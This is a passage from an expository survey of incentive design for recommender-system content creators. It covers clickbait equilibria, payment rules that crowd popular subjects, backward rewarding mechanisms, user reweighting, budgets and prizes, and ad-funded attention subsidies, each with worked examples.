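A platform that knows the truth about every item can still fail to get this result. If it always shows the most valuable item, and no rival is worth more than 0.7, the creator of the best item will push its click rate to 1, and a showing will be worth only 0.6. Ranking items by $u$ doesn't help, because a showing of the exaggerated item is still worth more than a showing of any rival, which is worth at most 0.51.

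Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm favours items that could still turn out to have the highest value after the click. It records each item's clicks and value, and permanently drops an item once the data show that its click rate doesn't match its value. It is very unlikely to drop an item that is presented honestly. The researchers proved that in every equilibrium the best item's click rate is close to the ideal one, and gets closer the longer the system runs. Creators of weaker items may exaggerate more. The algorithm seldom shows these items, so it gathers little evidence against them, and their creators have less to lose from removal, like the low-ability creator above.

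In a simulation, four creators adjusted their click rates after each of 20 rounds of 50,000 recommendations. Under the new algorithm, the best item ended up close to its ideal click rate, while under a standard learning algorithm all four click rates stayed close to 1. The new algorithm did worse than the standard one at first because it removed every item and then had to choose among them at random.

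In the model, creators can't improve their items or change thumbnails partway through, and a removed creator can't return under another name. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023) also uses the threat of removal, but to address low effort. Removing producers who put in too little effort guarantees that effort does not fall to zero in equilibrium.

Delayed pay helps when faking tends to be discovered later, for example when a platform identifies a network of fake accounts. In the example with $\gamma = 0.75$, holding back the low-ability creator's whole reward for three months is enough if at least a quarter of fakers are exposed by then. Honest creators have to wait too, so if money in three months is worth 2% less to them than money now, the reward has to rise from 1 to about 1.02. For a creator with rent to pay, the delay may reduce the money's value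 by much more than 2%.

The platform can also base part of the reward on a signal that gaming doesn't affect, such as answers from randomly chosen viewers. A creator who fakes the metric then loses that part. At least $c_\theta - \gamma_\theta$ of the pay for each unit has to depend on the signal. For the low-ability creator at $\gamma = 0.75$, the platform could pay 0.75 for the metric and 0.25 for the survey result. At $\gamma = 0.25$, at least 0.75 of her reward of 1 would have to depend on the survey. Noise in the survey makes her income riskier, but the platform doesn't have to accuse anyone, and the remedy still works on creators who have nothing to lose.

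### What a platform cannot achieve without payments

A platform that rewards creators only with exposure may also be unable to get them to report truthfully how many users they need. In Boutilier and colleagues' example of two creators and eight users, three users prefer creator P2, who will leave if she draws fewer than four. Suppose that only P2 knows whether she needs three users or four. If she needs four, the platform should send her one user who slightly prefers P1, which lowers user welfare by 0.1. If she needs three, the platform should give every user their best match. But P2 always wants more users, so she will say four in either case. She won't say five if P1 needs four, because the platform could not satisfy both and might drop her. Boutilier and colleagues expect creators to exaggerate in this way, though not by too much.

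Only rules that ignore P2's answer give her no reason to lie. Always sending her four users wastes 0.1 per period whenever three would have been enough, and always sending her three loses 1.8 per period whenever she needed four, so neither rule gives users the best result in both cases.

The platform could charge P2 money for the harm her extra user causes, which is 0.1 plus whatever P1 loses. If a user is worth the same to both creators, P2 would pay this only if she needed the fourth user to stay. In the early 1970s, the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves used such charges to make honest reporting the best choice whatever others report. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the money collected generally doesn't match the cost of the project it is meant to fund.

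Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a much more restrictive result for rules that don't use payments. If there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences over them, the only rule that always makes honesty each person's best choice is dictatorship, in which one participant always gets her favourite outcome. Creators' preferences are narrower than the theorem allows, since nearly all of them want more exposure, but P2's case shows that this doesn't remove the conflict. A platform that can combine exposure with cash has more ways to make honesty each creator's best choice.

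Some designers therefore accept small violations of incentive compatibility. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies systems that recommend strategies to players, such as routes to drivers, rather than content to users. Its method maximises total welfare while limiting both a player's average gain from lying or ignoring the advice and her average gain from staying out. In a repeated game of chicken, methods that pursued welfare alone achieved slightly more welfare, but left players with several times as much to gain from lying. In a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, taking incentives into account usually raised welfare as well. Guresti and colleagues think this is because their method tried out more kinds of behaviour during training.

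A small gain from cheating can lead to a large change in behaviour. If the platform in the two-type example paid the high-ability creator 2.4 instead of 2.5, she would gain only 0.1 by posing as low-ability, but quality would fall from 4 units to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues' result is more reassuring for a designer because it limits both how far the best creator's behaviour departs from the ideal and how much she gains by departing from it.

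### How much creators have to know

Incentive guarantees differ in what they assume creators know about one another.

| Guarantee | When honest work is a creator's best choice | What she has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | Whatever other creators do | The rule and her own costs |
| Bayesian | On average over rivals' possible types, if they are honest too | Also how common each type is |
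| Nash equilibrium | Given what rivals are actually doing | Also how rivals will behave |

The original two-type scheme has a dominant-strategy guarantee if a creator's metric does not depend on her rivals. Suppose instead that there are two creators, and the platform splits a pot of 3.5 equally among those who produce 4 units, while still paying 1 for a single unit. A high-ability creator who thinks her rival is equally likely to be of either type expects 2.625 from the pot, for a profit of 0.625. That beats the 0.5 profit from a single unit, so the scheme is incentive compatible in the Bayesian sense. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that her rival is also high-ability, she expects only 2.1 from the pot, for a profit of 0.1, so she produces a single unit. The guarantee then fails because of her beliefs, even though her costs and the payment rule are the same.

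If both creators are high-ability and know it, there are two equilibria, one in which the first produces 4 units and the second produces 1, and one in which they swap roles. They can't tell from the rule which to expect. If each expects the other to produce 1 unit, both produce 4 and lose 0.25. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a more extreme case, an auction between one buyer and one seller with infinitely many equilibria, some of which achieve as much as any scheme could while others achieve nothing.

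A designer should therefore ask whether a guarantee covers every equilibrium or only one. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) sets a minimum standard by calling a mechanism stable if it always has at least one equilibrium in which creators don't randomise. Engagement ranking in Immorlica and colleagues' model would fail that test. Ai and colleagues state their constraints as averages over rivals' costs, but their scheme meets a stronger condition, that a creator would not regret reporting honestly even after learning everyone else's costs.

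Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof covers every equilibrium but doesn't show how creators would find one. Creators could do so if they knew how far their items fall short of the best, but real creators rarely know that. In the simulation, creators didn't know this and moved their click rates in whichever direction brought more clicks. The best item still ended up close to its ideal click rate, but only after creators had gone through the same 50,000 recommendations many times, with every removed item restored at the start of each round.

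## Setting a payment formula when creators compete for the same users

A reward scheme that nobody can game may still leave many users with nothing to watch. Suppose two creators each make one video. Twenty users want a popular subject and nine want a niche one. Each user watches at most one video, and only on the subject they want. The platform pays creators 1 for each user they serve, and creators who choose the same subject share its users equally. If both choose the popular subject, each earns 10. A creator who switched to the niche subject would earn only 9, so both stay, and the nine users who want the niche subject have nothing to watch.

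Doubling the pay rate would not help, because a creator whose rival covers the popular subject would still earn more by covering it too (20) than by covering the niche (18). The popular subject is also the better choice if the rival picks the niche, since at the original rate it pays 20 instead of 4.5. The only equilibrium is therefore for both creators to cover the popular subject. This serves 20 users, while one creator on each subject would serve all 29.

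### Why common payment rules crowd popular subjects

*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* proves that a whole family of payment rules has this flaw. In its model, each video has a match score between 0 and 1 for each user, and the payment rule turns the scores for that user into a reward for each creator. A *merit-based monotone mechanism* is a rule that satisfies four conditions:

1. *Normality*: a video with a score of 0 earns nothing, and a perfect match without competition earns something.
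2. *Fairness*: a video with a higher score earns at least as much as one with a lower score.
3. *Negative externality*: a creator's reward never rises because a rival's score has risen.
4. *Monotonicity*: the total that creators earn from a user never falls when one of their scores rises.

The first three conditions make a rule merit-based. Paying 1 per user served satisfies all four, since the total stays at 1 when a second creator matches the same user. Rewarding creators with exposure and the engagement-based rule that the paper examines also satisfy all four.

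Monotonicity causes the crowding. Let $\pi_k$ be the total a rule pays out for one user when $k$ creators match her perfectly. In the example, two creators on the popular subject earn $20\pi_2/2 = 10\pi_2$ each, while one who moved to the niche would earn $9\pi_1$. Monotonicity requires $\pi_2 \geq \pi_1$, so the popular subject always pays more.

The paper's general result concerns what it calls *trend versus niche* settings. There are $n$ creators, who can make anything at no cost, and $2n$ users. Of these users, $n+1$ want the trend, and each of the others wants a different niche subject. If $k$ creators serve the trend, each earns

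$$\frac{(n+1)\,\pi_k}{k} > \pi_k \ge \pi_1.$$

The first inequality holds because $k$ is at most $n$, and the second follows from monotonicity. A niche subject pays a creator at most $\pi_1$, and less if she shares it. Every creator therefore does best by making the trend, whatever the others do.

The welfare loss depends on how many items each user sees. If a feed has $K$ slots and users give each equal attention, total welfare is $(n+1)K$ when all $n$ creators follow the trend. The best arrangement puts $K$ creators on the trend and the other $n-K$ on separate niches, which adds $n-K$. With many creators, the equilibrium therefore achieves about $K/(K+1)$ of the best welfare, which is half with one slot and five sixths with five. The loss is larger if users give less attention to lower slots. With the attention weights in the paper's simulations, where the fifth slot counts 39% as much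 as the first, the equilibrium achieves about 75% of the best welfare with five slots.

These rules fail when a subject is so popular that sharing its audience with many other creators is still worth more to a creator than serving a niche. If the niche in the opening example had 11 users instead of nine, one creator would move there without any change in the rule.

### Paying creators for what they add

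The paper's solution is to keep the first three conditions and drop monotonicity. Its *backward rewarding mechanism* ranks the creators by their match scores for a user, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$. In the simplest version, the creator in position $i$ earns

$$M_i = \sum_{k=i}^{n} f_k\,(\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}), \qquad \sigma_{n+1} = 0,$$

where the platform chooses the rates $f_1 \ge f_2 \ge \dots \ge f_n \ge 0$. Each $f_k$ is what a creator earns per unit of match that exactly $k$ creators provide. The full version lets the rates vary with the score and replaces each product with an integral. The name reflects the fact that a creator's reward depends only on her own position and score and on the scores of those ranked below her.

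Users in the opening example watch only one video, so the platform sets $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$. For each user, the better-matched creator then earns $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$, the difference in how well the two creators match that user, and the other creator earns nothing. If both match a user perfectly, neither earns anything from that user.

| Creators' choices | Pay of 1 per user, shared | Backward rule | Users served |
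|---|---|---|---|
| Both popular | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 20 |
| One on each subject | 20 and 9 | 20 and 9 | 29 |
| Both niche | 4.5 and 4.5 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

If both creators cover the popular subject, either can gain 9 by moving to the niche and would lose 9 by moving back. Every equilibrium in which creators don't randomise now serves all 29 users.

In the table, a creator who moves changes her own pay by as much as she changes the number of users served. Moving from the crowded popular subject to the niche raises both by 9, and moving from a crowded niche to the popular subject raises both by 20. Game theorists would call the number of users served a *potential function*, a quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever she alone changes her choice. Every profitable move raises the potential, which cannot rise forever when creators have a finite number of options,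 so they eventually reach an equilibrium.

The platform can make the potential equal to welfare by setting each slot's rate to the attention users give that slot. Suppose a user gives the second slot half as much attention as the first and ignores the third, and three videos have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The rates are then 1, 0.5 and 0. The first creator earns 1 × (0.9 − 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.35, the second earns 0.05 and the third earns nothing. The user gets a value of 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. Without the first video she would get 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is lower by 0.35, the same amount the first creator earns.

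With these rates, a creator's pay always equals the value that users would lose if her video disappeared. The value users would get without her doesn't depend on what she makes, so she can raise her profit only by raising the total value users get minus her costs. Clarke and Groves's charges use the same idea, but here creators don't have to report anything.

The rates have to reflect what users want. If users in the opening example valued a second video on the popular subject half as much as the first, two popular videos would be worth 20 × 1.5 = 30, more than the 29 from one video on each subject. The platform would set $f_2 = 0.5$, so each creator would earn 10 from the popular subject and both would rightly stay there. The original rule, which splits 1 per user equally, would pay them the same amount. It fails in the opening example because a second video on the popular subject is worth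 nothing to users there.

The backward rule always has an equilibrium with the highest possible welfare, but creators may settle on a worse one. Suppose creator A matches popular-subject users at 0.8 and niche users at 1, while creator B matches them at 1 and 0.6. Welfare is 29 if B makes the popular subject and A the niche. If they start the other way round, A earns 16 and B earns 5.4, and welfare is only 21.4. Neither would switch alone, because A would then earn only 3.6 and B only 4. This cannot happen in trend versus niche settings, where every equilibrium without randomising has the highest possible welfare.

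In simulations with ten creators, backward rules produced more welfare than rules based on exposure or engagement. Most of the gain went to users with less common tastes. The advantage was smaller when creators found it harder to change what they made. A backward rule with the wrong rates still did better than the exposure and engagement rules. If the platform doesn't know the attention weights, it can use the search suggested in the paper, in which it changes one rate slightly, simulates how creators would respond, and keeps the change if welfare rises.

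The formula is hard to use in practice because it is expensive. In the example, the platform pays out 29, the videos' full value to users. If it paid only 30% of that, creators would weigh 30% of users' value against their own full costs, and they would not make some worthwhile videos. The paper leaves open how to work within a budget, and it assumes that the platform knows the match scores exactly.

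### Changing how much each user counts

A platform can also keep its payment rule and pay more for serving some users than others. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, blame crowding on what creators cannot see. The platform knows which users are poorly served, while creators find out by making small changes and checking whether their rewards rise. The platform can pass on what it knows through the following procedure:

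1. Sort users into groups and give each group a weight of 1.
2. Multiply the reward for serving each user by her group's weight, and give creators a set period to respond.
3. Measure the average satisfaction $\bar\pi_l$ of each group $l$ over that period.
4. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{-\alpha\bar\pi_l}$, so that the weights of satisfied groups fall. A larger $\alpha$ makes them fall faster.
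5. Rescale the weights so that they average 1, and keep each one between a minimum and a maximum, such as 0.2 and 5.
6. Repeat from the second step.

Halving the majority's weight fixes the opening example. If both creators stayed on the popular subject, they would earn 5 each, so one moves to the niche and earns 9. The other is then the only creator on the popular subject and earns 10. The platform pays out 19, less than the 20 it paid when nine users had nothing to watch.

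The procedure finds a suitable weight by itself. At first, satisfaction is 1 in the majority and 0 in the niche. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first update multiplies the majority's weight by 0.61 and leaves the niche's unchanged. After rescaling, the weights are 0.76 and 1.24. Two creators on the popular subject now earn 7.6 each, while one in the niche would earn 11.2, so one creator moves there. Both groups are then fully satisfied, so later updates multiply both weights by the same factor, and rescaling returns them to 0.76 and 1.24.

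The platform can overshoot if it updates the weights too often. The example works as long as the majority's weight is between 22.5% and 90% of the niche's. Below that range, both creators prefer the niche and 20 users get nothing. If the platform makes three updates before either creator moves, the ratio falls to 22.3%. The platform should wait for creators to respond before it changes the weights again.

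Yao and colleagues prove that a small update improves welfare when there are many creators and users divide evenly into groups with no tastes in common. For more realistic populations, the evidence comes from simulations and one live test. In a simulation with 200 creators, who all started close to the largest group's tastes, reweighting raised total welfare. Reweighting payments helped small groups and slightly hurt large ones. The platform can also apply the weights to exposure, letting a wider range of creators reach the groups that need them. In the same simulation, this raised average satisfaction in every group.

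Yao and colleagues ran a three-week live test that used exposure as the reward, on a large short-video platform that the paper does not name. They set up two separate arms, each with 3% of the platform's creators and 3% of its users, and users saw videos only from creators in their own arm. The platform normally considers only the 1% of new videos with the highest predicted relevance to a user. In the test arm, groups with higher weights could receive a larger share of new videos, from the top 5% up to the top 90%. The platform updated the weights daily for hundreds of groups, and the test used likes per impression as a proxy for welfare.

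| Outcome | Change compared with the control arm |
|---|---|
| Likes per impression | +1.13% |
| Impressions of new videos | +0.76% |
| Impressions of videos less than two hours old | +3.7% |
| Topics watched per user | +0.71% |
| Daily active creators with more than 1,000 followers | +0.17% |
| Other daily active creators | +0.06% |

Likes per impression rose by 0.43% in the five largest groups, which made up about a quarter of the traffic, and by 1.36% in the smallest groups, which made up another quarter. Daily activity among creators with more than 1,000 followers was 0.2% below the control arm in the first week, 0.24% above it in the second and 0.48% above in the third. Yao and colleagues suggest that most creators needed more time to respond.

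These results are encouraging for reweighting exposure but provide little evidence about reweighting pay. Likes are a form of engagement, so they share its weaknesses as a proxy for user welfare. Users could have liked more videos because the platform matched them better with existing ones. Yao and colleagues infer that creators made more content for niche groups, but they don't report what creators made. The weights also responded to changes in each group's like rate over the previous two days, so a group that had always been badly served would have gained little.

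### Fixed shares, budgets and prizes

Three proposals address problems that the backward rule leaves unsolved. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) considers creators who build on each other's work. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to divide a limited budget without knowing creators' costs. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) shows how to divide a prize among creators ranked by quality.

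| Rule | Assumptions | Guarantee | What the platform must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Each creator's effort can improve others' work and make their own effort more productive | One equilibrium is at least as good as any other for every creator and for total quality | Quality; to choose the best shares, also creators' costs and who benefits from whom |
| Budgeted contributions | Creators only decide whether to join; each adds less when more have joined; each one's cost is a small part of the budget | Every equilibrium without randomising achieves about half the best value the budget could buy, or more | What the group is worth with and without each creator |
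| Rank prizes | Creators are identical and compete only on quality | The best division of the prize for a chosen goal | The quality ranking and how steeply costs rise |

Under the fixed-share rule, creator $i$ receives $p_i Q_i$, where $Q_i$ is her content's quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and $p_i$ is a share of users' attention that the platform sets in advance. The shares add up to at most 1. If her quality is below 1, the platform keeps the rest of her share instead of giving it to her rivals. Her reward therefore doesn't fall when a rival improves. It may even rise if, for example, she writes with an AI tool that draws on other creators' articles, because their effort then makes hers more productive.

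Suppose two creators have a share of 0.5 each, and full effort costs 0.3. A creator who works alone reaches a quality of 0.5 and earns 0.25, which doesn't cover her cost. If both work, each reaches a quality of 1 and earns 0.5, for a profit of 0.2. The paper's guarantee describes this second outcome, an equilibrium where creators will stay if they start at full effort. But if both start idle, neither gains by being the first to work, so the platform may have to help them coordinate.

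Contests between creators may never reach a stable outcome. Suppose two equally able creators compete for a winner-takes-all prize of 1, and full effort costs 0.75. If they tie below full effort, either can win outright by working slightly harder. If they tie at full effort, each receives 0.5 and so loses 0.25. One then gives up, the other reduces their effort, and the first starts competing again. *Content Creation with Spillovers* shows that dividing the prize in proportion to quality can also leave no equilibrium unless creators randomise.

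Finding the best fixed shares is computationally hard, and so is approximating them. When the pattern of who helps whom is random and there are many creators, a simple method comes close to optimal. The platform selects the creators with the lowest costs and gives each a share just large enough to cover her cost, given the help she gets from the others. This method requires the platform to know creators' costs, which they have reason to exaggerate.

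Fixed shares also don't solve the problem in the opening example. If each creator earned a fixed amount for every user whose taste her video matched, both would choose the popular subject. The paper measures welfare by adding up the quality of all content, so a second video on a popular subject counts in full even if nobody needs it.

Anagnostides and colleagues' rule does discourage duplicates. If the set of creators who have joined is $S$, the budget is $B$ and the value of their content is $v(S)$, creator $i$ receives

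$$B\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

Each creator receives a share of the budget equal to the proportion of the total value that would disappear without her. With a budget of 10, a creator who serves the 20 majority users would receive 10 × 20/29 = 6.9, and one who serves the nine niche users would receive 3.1. If a second creator offered the majority the same thing, neither would add any value, so both would receive nothing. A second creator with any costs would therefore not enter. Total payments never exceed the budget, and creators never have to report their costs.

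When a payment formula ignores costs, some of the budget can go to people who would have worked for less. Suppose the budget is 100, and an established creator with no costs provides a value of 100. Ten others could each add 11 at a cost of 10. If one of them joined, she would receive 100 × 11/111 = 9.9, which is less than her cost, so she stays out, and so do the rest. The established creator receives the whole budget and users get a value of 100, although paying the other ten their costs would have raised it to 210. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that outcomes are never much worse than half the best possible when each creator's cost is a small part of the budget, and that no rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half without using chance.

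A better-known way to divide value is the *Shapley value*, which averages what a creator adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Anagnostides and colleagues mention that Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, estimates Shapley values to pay publishers. They found an example with four creators in which Shapley payments never produce a stable group, because each arrival or departure gives someone else a reason to join or leave. But if creators keep learning from experience, Shapley payments achieve about half the best possible value on average.

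The budgeted rule is for creators who decide only whether to take part. When creators can choose what to make, the paper's guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. The backward rule handles that choice better, but it has no budget limit.

Golrezaei and colleagues leave out differences in taste, so creators compete only on quality. The platform shows the $k$-th best item with probability $p_k$, and these probabilities are the prizes. To maximise the quality of what users see, the platform should always show the best item. To maximise the average quality of everything creators make, it should give equal exposure to every item except the worst, provided each improvement costs more than the last. With three creators and a cost equal to the square of quality, the two rules compare as follows.

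| Prizes for first, second and third | Average quality shown to users | Average quality of all items |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

With ten creators, the average quality of all items is 0.18 under winner-takes-all and 0.31 when everyone but the last gets an equal prize. However, the content users see is much better under winner-takes-all, with an average quality of 0.69 instead of 0.32. A platform that cares about both measures should give the top item the largest prize, the middle ones equal prizes and the last one nothing. The middle prizes can range from zero to the size of the top one. These results help a platform divide exposure within one subject, but they don't show how to get creators to cover another.

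### Whether creators would accept pay that falls as a subject fills up

A creator who has served the same 20 users well for a year might reasonably object to losing all her income because someone else has made an equally good video. She might also find it hard to understand why she lost it. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* defends such losses by analogy with ordinary markets, where a firm's profits usually fall when a weak competitor improves, and the two firms' combined profits can fall too. The paper offers no evidence about how creators would react.

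Creators already accept some loss of pay when others compete with them. Under the original rule, a second creator on the popular subject cuts the first one's pay from 20 to 10. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a similar effect in music streaming, where the common *pro-rata* rule pays each artist according to her share of all streams on the platform. If other artists' streams grow and the pool of money stays the same, she earns less. The backward rule makes the drop steeper, but it never cuts a creator's pay for making her own video a better match.

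A platform can make the drop much smaller without losing the benefit. In the opening example, any second rate below 0.45 persuades one creator to move. With $f_2 = 0.4$, two creators on the popular subject would earn 8 each, and the niche would pay 9. The smaller drop would also make it harder to harm a rival. With $f_2 = 0$, anyone willing to work for nothing could eliminate a creator's income by copying her video, while with $f_2 = 0.4$ she would keep 8 of her 20.

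The platform could also present the change as a bonus. If it kept paying 1 per majority user and offered 1.20 per niche user, a creator who moved to the niche would earn 10.8 instead of 10. This would be easier for creators to accept, because nobody's rate would fall and they would only need to understand that the platform pays more for some audiences. However, the platform would pay out 30.8 instead of 20. It could announce the bonus before creators choose their next project, so that they wouldn't find out only afterwards that a subject was full.

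Creators can respond to a formula without understanding all of it. Both papers on crowding simulate creators who know only what they earn, try a small change and keep it if their pay rises. But creators must also trust the rule. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that a rule should pay equal contributors equally, because creators may see highly discriminatory rules as unfair and decide not to take part. By that standard, fixed shares are the hardest to defend, since two creators with the same quality can earn different amounts. Audience bonuses are easier to defend, because creators who serve a given user equally well earn the same rate.

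## Deciding between exposure and cash as the reward

A platform can give most of these rewards as money or as views. Views require no cash, but each one takes up a user's time. If the extra viewers enjoy the video, exposure rewards its creator without making anyone worse off. If they don't, the platform has used attention that could have gone to a better video or an advertisement.

Creators value views partly because they can sell them to sponsors. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, the economists Chen, Li and Preuss cite a projection that sponsored posts would bring in 59% of US social media creators' revenue in 2026, compared with 24.4% from platform payments. They model how a platform should allocate attention when creators value it this much.

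### How an ad-funded platform spends attention

The platform in the model has no rivals and earns all its money from adverts. Each creator works on one subject, and each viewer cares about one subject. A creator with ability $\theta$ who puts in effort $e$ makes content of quality $\theta e$, and an audience of $X$ viewers is worth $u(X)$ to her. A viewer who values quality at $v$ gains $v\theta e - c$ from a video on her subject, where $c$ is the value of her time. She loses $c$ on any other video or advert. She can't skip parts of the feed but will leave if the whole feed isn't worth her time, so good content lets the platform show more adverts.

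Suppose first that the platform knows everyone's ability and tastes. It can then demand effort that costs a creator exactly what her audience is worth to her, so $e = u(X)$. Chen, Li and Preuss show that it should recommend a video on the viewer's subject whenever this index is positive:

$$\underbrace{v\theta e - c}_{\text{direct value}} \;+\; \underbrace{u'(X)\,\theta\,V}_{\text{network effect}}$$

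Here $V$ is the sum of the valuations of all viewers who care about the creator's subject and see her work. One more viewer makes her audience more valuable to her, so she works harder, and all those viewers get a better video. For a viewer who cares about a different subject, the direct value is $-c$.

In an example with four subjects, 100 viewers each, an average valuation of 1, $c = 1$ and $u(X) = \sqrt{X}$, a creator of ability 0.3 who reaches all 100 viewers on her subject makes content of quality 3. Showing it to one person with no interest in the subject wastes 1 unit of that person's time but raises quality by about 0.015 for each of the 100 interested viewers, a total gain of 1.5. The platform should keep adding uninterested viewers until the gain from one more falls to 1, which happens after 125. Chen, Li and Preuss call recommendations with a negative direct value *attention subsidies*.

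| Ability | Interested viewers | Uninterested viewers | Quality | Total viewer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.12 | 100 | 0 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 125 | 4.5 | 225 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 300 | 10 | 600 |

The platform should give a creator either a substantial audience or none, so exposure jumps from zero as ability increases. The paper calls this jump the *attention cliff*. If the platform showed the creator of ability 0.12 to only 25 people, she would make content of quality 0.6, and each viewer would lose 0.4. She needs about 70 viewers before her work is worth watching.

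Viewers of the creator's own subject can also provide a subsidy. Suppose half of the 100 value quality at 1.5 and half at 0.5. If only the keen half saw the creator of ability 0.12, their total surplus would be 13.6. Showing her to everyone raises the keen half's surplus to 40 but leaves the lukewarm half 20 worse off, for a net surplus of 20.

If views bring diminishing returns and viewers on the same subject don't differ too much, three cutoffs describe the whole policy. With $n$ viewers on the subject, $N$ viewers in all and an average valuation of $\bar v$, they are

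$$\theta_1 = \frac{c}{\bar v\,u(n)}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{c}{n\bar v\,u'(n)}, \qquad \theta_3 = \frac{c}{n\bar v\,u'(N)}.$$

A creator below $\theta_1$ gets no audience, and one between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ reaches everyone interested in her subject. Above $\theta_2$ the platform adds other viewers, and above $\theta_3$ everybody sees her. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

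### Ad funding compared with serving viewers

A planner who had the same information and wanted only to maximise viewers' total welfare would make the same recommendations, but would remove the adverts and let viewers keep the surplus.

The two policies differ when ability and valuations are hidden. The platform can still see quality and subject, but it has to leave able creators an information rent, and it can't charge keen viewers more adverts than lukewarm ones for the same feed. Once every active creator reaches all the viewers on her subject, the index for adding an uninterested viewer becomes

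$$u'(X)\,\Phi(\theta)\,n\,v_{\min} - c, \qquad \Phi(\theta) = \theta - \frac{1-F(\theta)}{f(\theta)}$$

where $F(\theta)$ is the share of creators with ability up to $\theta$, $f$ is the matching density and $v_{\min}$ is the lowest valuation on the subject. $\Phi(\theta)$ adjusts ability for information rent, as the virtual cost in Ai and colleagues' scheme does for a creator's reported cost. The platform uses $v_{\min}$ because the least keen viewer limits how many adverts it can show. The planner also has to use $\Phi(\theta)$, but counts the average valuation $\bar v$, since viewers' gains matter even if nobody can turn them into revenue.

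In the example, let ability range evenly from 0 to 1 and valuations from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Minimum ability to reach | Full information | Planner, hidden types | Platform, hidden types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers on her subject | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Some other viewers | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Hidden ability excludes far more creators here than ad funding does, but ad funding matters more to small subjects. With the same square-root reward, a subject needs a 56% larger audience to survive on the ad-funded platform than under the planner.

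The planner gives every creator at least as much exposure as the platform does, so viewers may see more videos they don't care about. A designer therefore needs to check whether poor matches lead to better content for someone else before concluding that a feed neglects its users.

Some creators' work also becomes more alike when their ability is hidden. Creators with ability between 0.56 and 0.63 all get the same audience on the platform and make content of the same quality, but the more able ones put in less effort.

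These results assume that the platform measures quality exactly, that creators can't game the measure, and that an uninterested viewer is worth as much to a creator as a fan is. Sponsors may well pay less for uninterested viewers. Chen, Li and Preuss find in a numerical example that subsidies survive when the value of outside attention varies, but a platform should expect subsidies to be weaker incentives than the table shows.

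### When cash should replace further exposure

Views become a poor reward once a creator has plenty of them. In an extension of the model, the platform can add a payment $T$ to the money value of her exposure, $\pi(X)$. A view given to an uninterested person displaces one advert view, and a dollar costs the platform $1/z$ advert views, where $z$ is its advertising revenue per view. To provide a total reward of $Y$, it therefore minimises

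$$X + \frac{T}{z} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \pi(X) + T \ge Y.$$

If each further view is worth less to the creator than the last, the platform should reward her with exposure until the next view is worth only $z$ to her, and with cash after that. Creators below a cutoff in ability then receive only views, while those above it all receive the same number of views, plus cash that increases with ability. Views from people interested in the subject come first, because by assumption they are worth more than $z$ to the creator, and those viewers also benefit from watching.

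Suppose $X$ thousand views are worth $200\sqrt{X}$ dollars to a creator, 100,000 people are interested in her subject, and the platform wants to give her a reward worth $4,000.

| Ad revenue per 1,000 views | Views given | Cash paid | Platform's cost | Cost using views alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 400,000 | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $8 | 156,250 | $1,500 | $1,950 | $2,400 |

The cost includes advertising revenue lost on views beyond the first 100,000. If that loss is $8 per thousand views, the platform stops at 156,250 views because the next thousand would be worth only $8 to the creator. It shows her work to about 56,000 uninterested people instead of 300,000. Chen, Li and Preuss prove more generally that as advertising revenue per view rises, a creator whose audience extends beyond her subject gets no more exposure than before and at least as much cash.

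In this model, restrictions on targeted advertising could make recommendations less accurate, because lower ad revenue makes views a cheaper way to reward creators. But more accurate recommendations make viewers better off only if viewers also get better content on their own subject. Otherwise, the platform fills the time saved with adverts, which are as bad for viewers as unwanted videos.

The simple cutoff can fail if views become more valuable above some threshold, for instance because sponsors work only with creators who have a large following. The platform may then pay cash up to a point, switch to giving creators a much larger audience, and go back to cash for still higher rewards.

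### Guaranteed views and a bounty for new creators

A new creator has no record, so the platform can't tell how much exposure she deserves. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, Felicia Nguyen addresses this with a test that uses both exposure and cash as rewards. The platform guarantees the new creator $m$ views. If at least $s$ of those viewers engage with her work, it gives her $H$ more views and a one-time payment $B$, called the *bounty*.

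Before she joins, the creator chooses her quality $\mu$, the probability that a viewer engages. Each engaged view is worth 1, and she receives a share $\alpha$ of it. If $P(\mu)$ is her probability of passing, a small improvement in quality creates a value of

$$M(\mu) = m + H\,P(\mu) + \mu H\,P'(\mu)$$

per unit. The first two terms are the views she already expects, each now more likely to lead to engagement. The last is the value of being more likely to pass. She receives only $\alpha M(\mu)$, so she puts in too little effort. The bounty adds $B\,P'(\mu)$ to her marginal reward, and it closes the gap at the ideal quality $\mu^*$ if

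$$B = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,M(\mu^*)}{P'(\mu^*)}.$$

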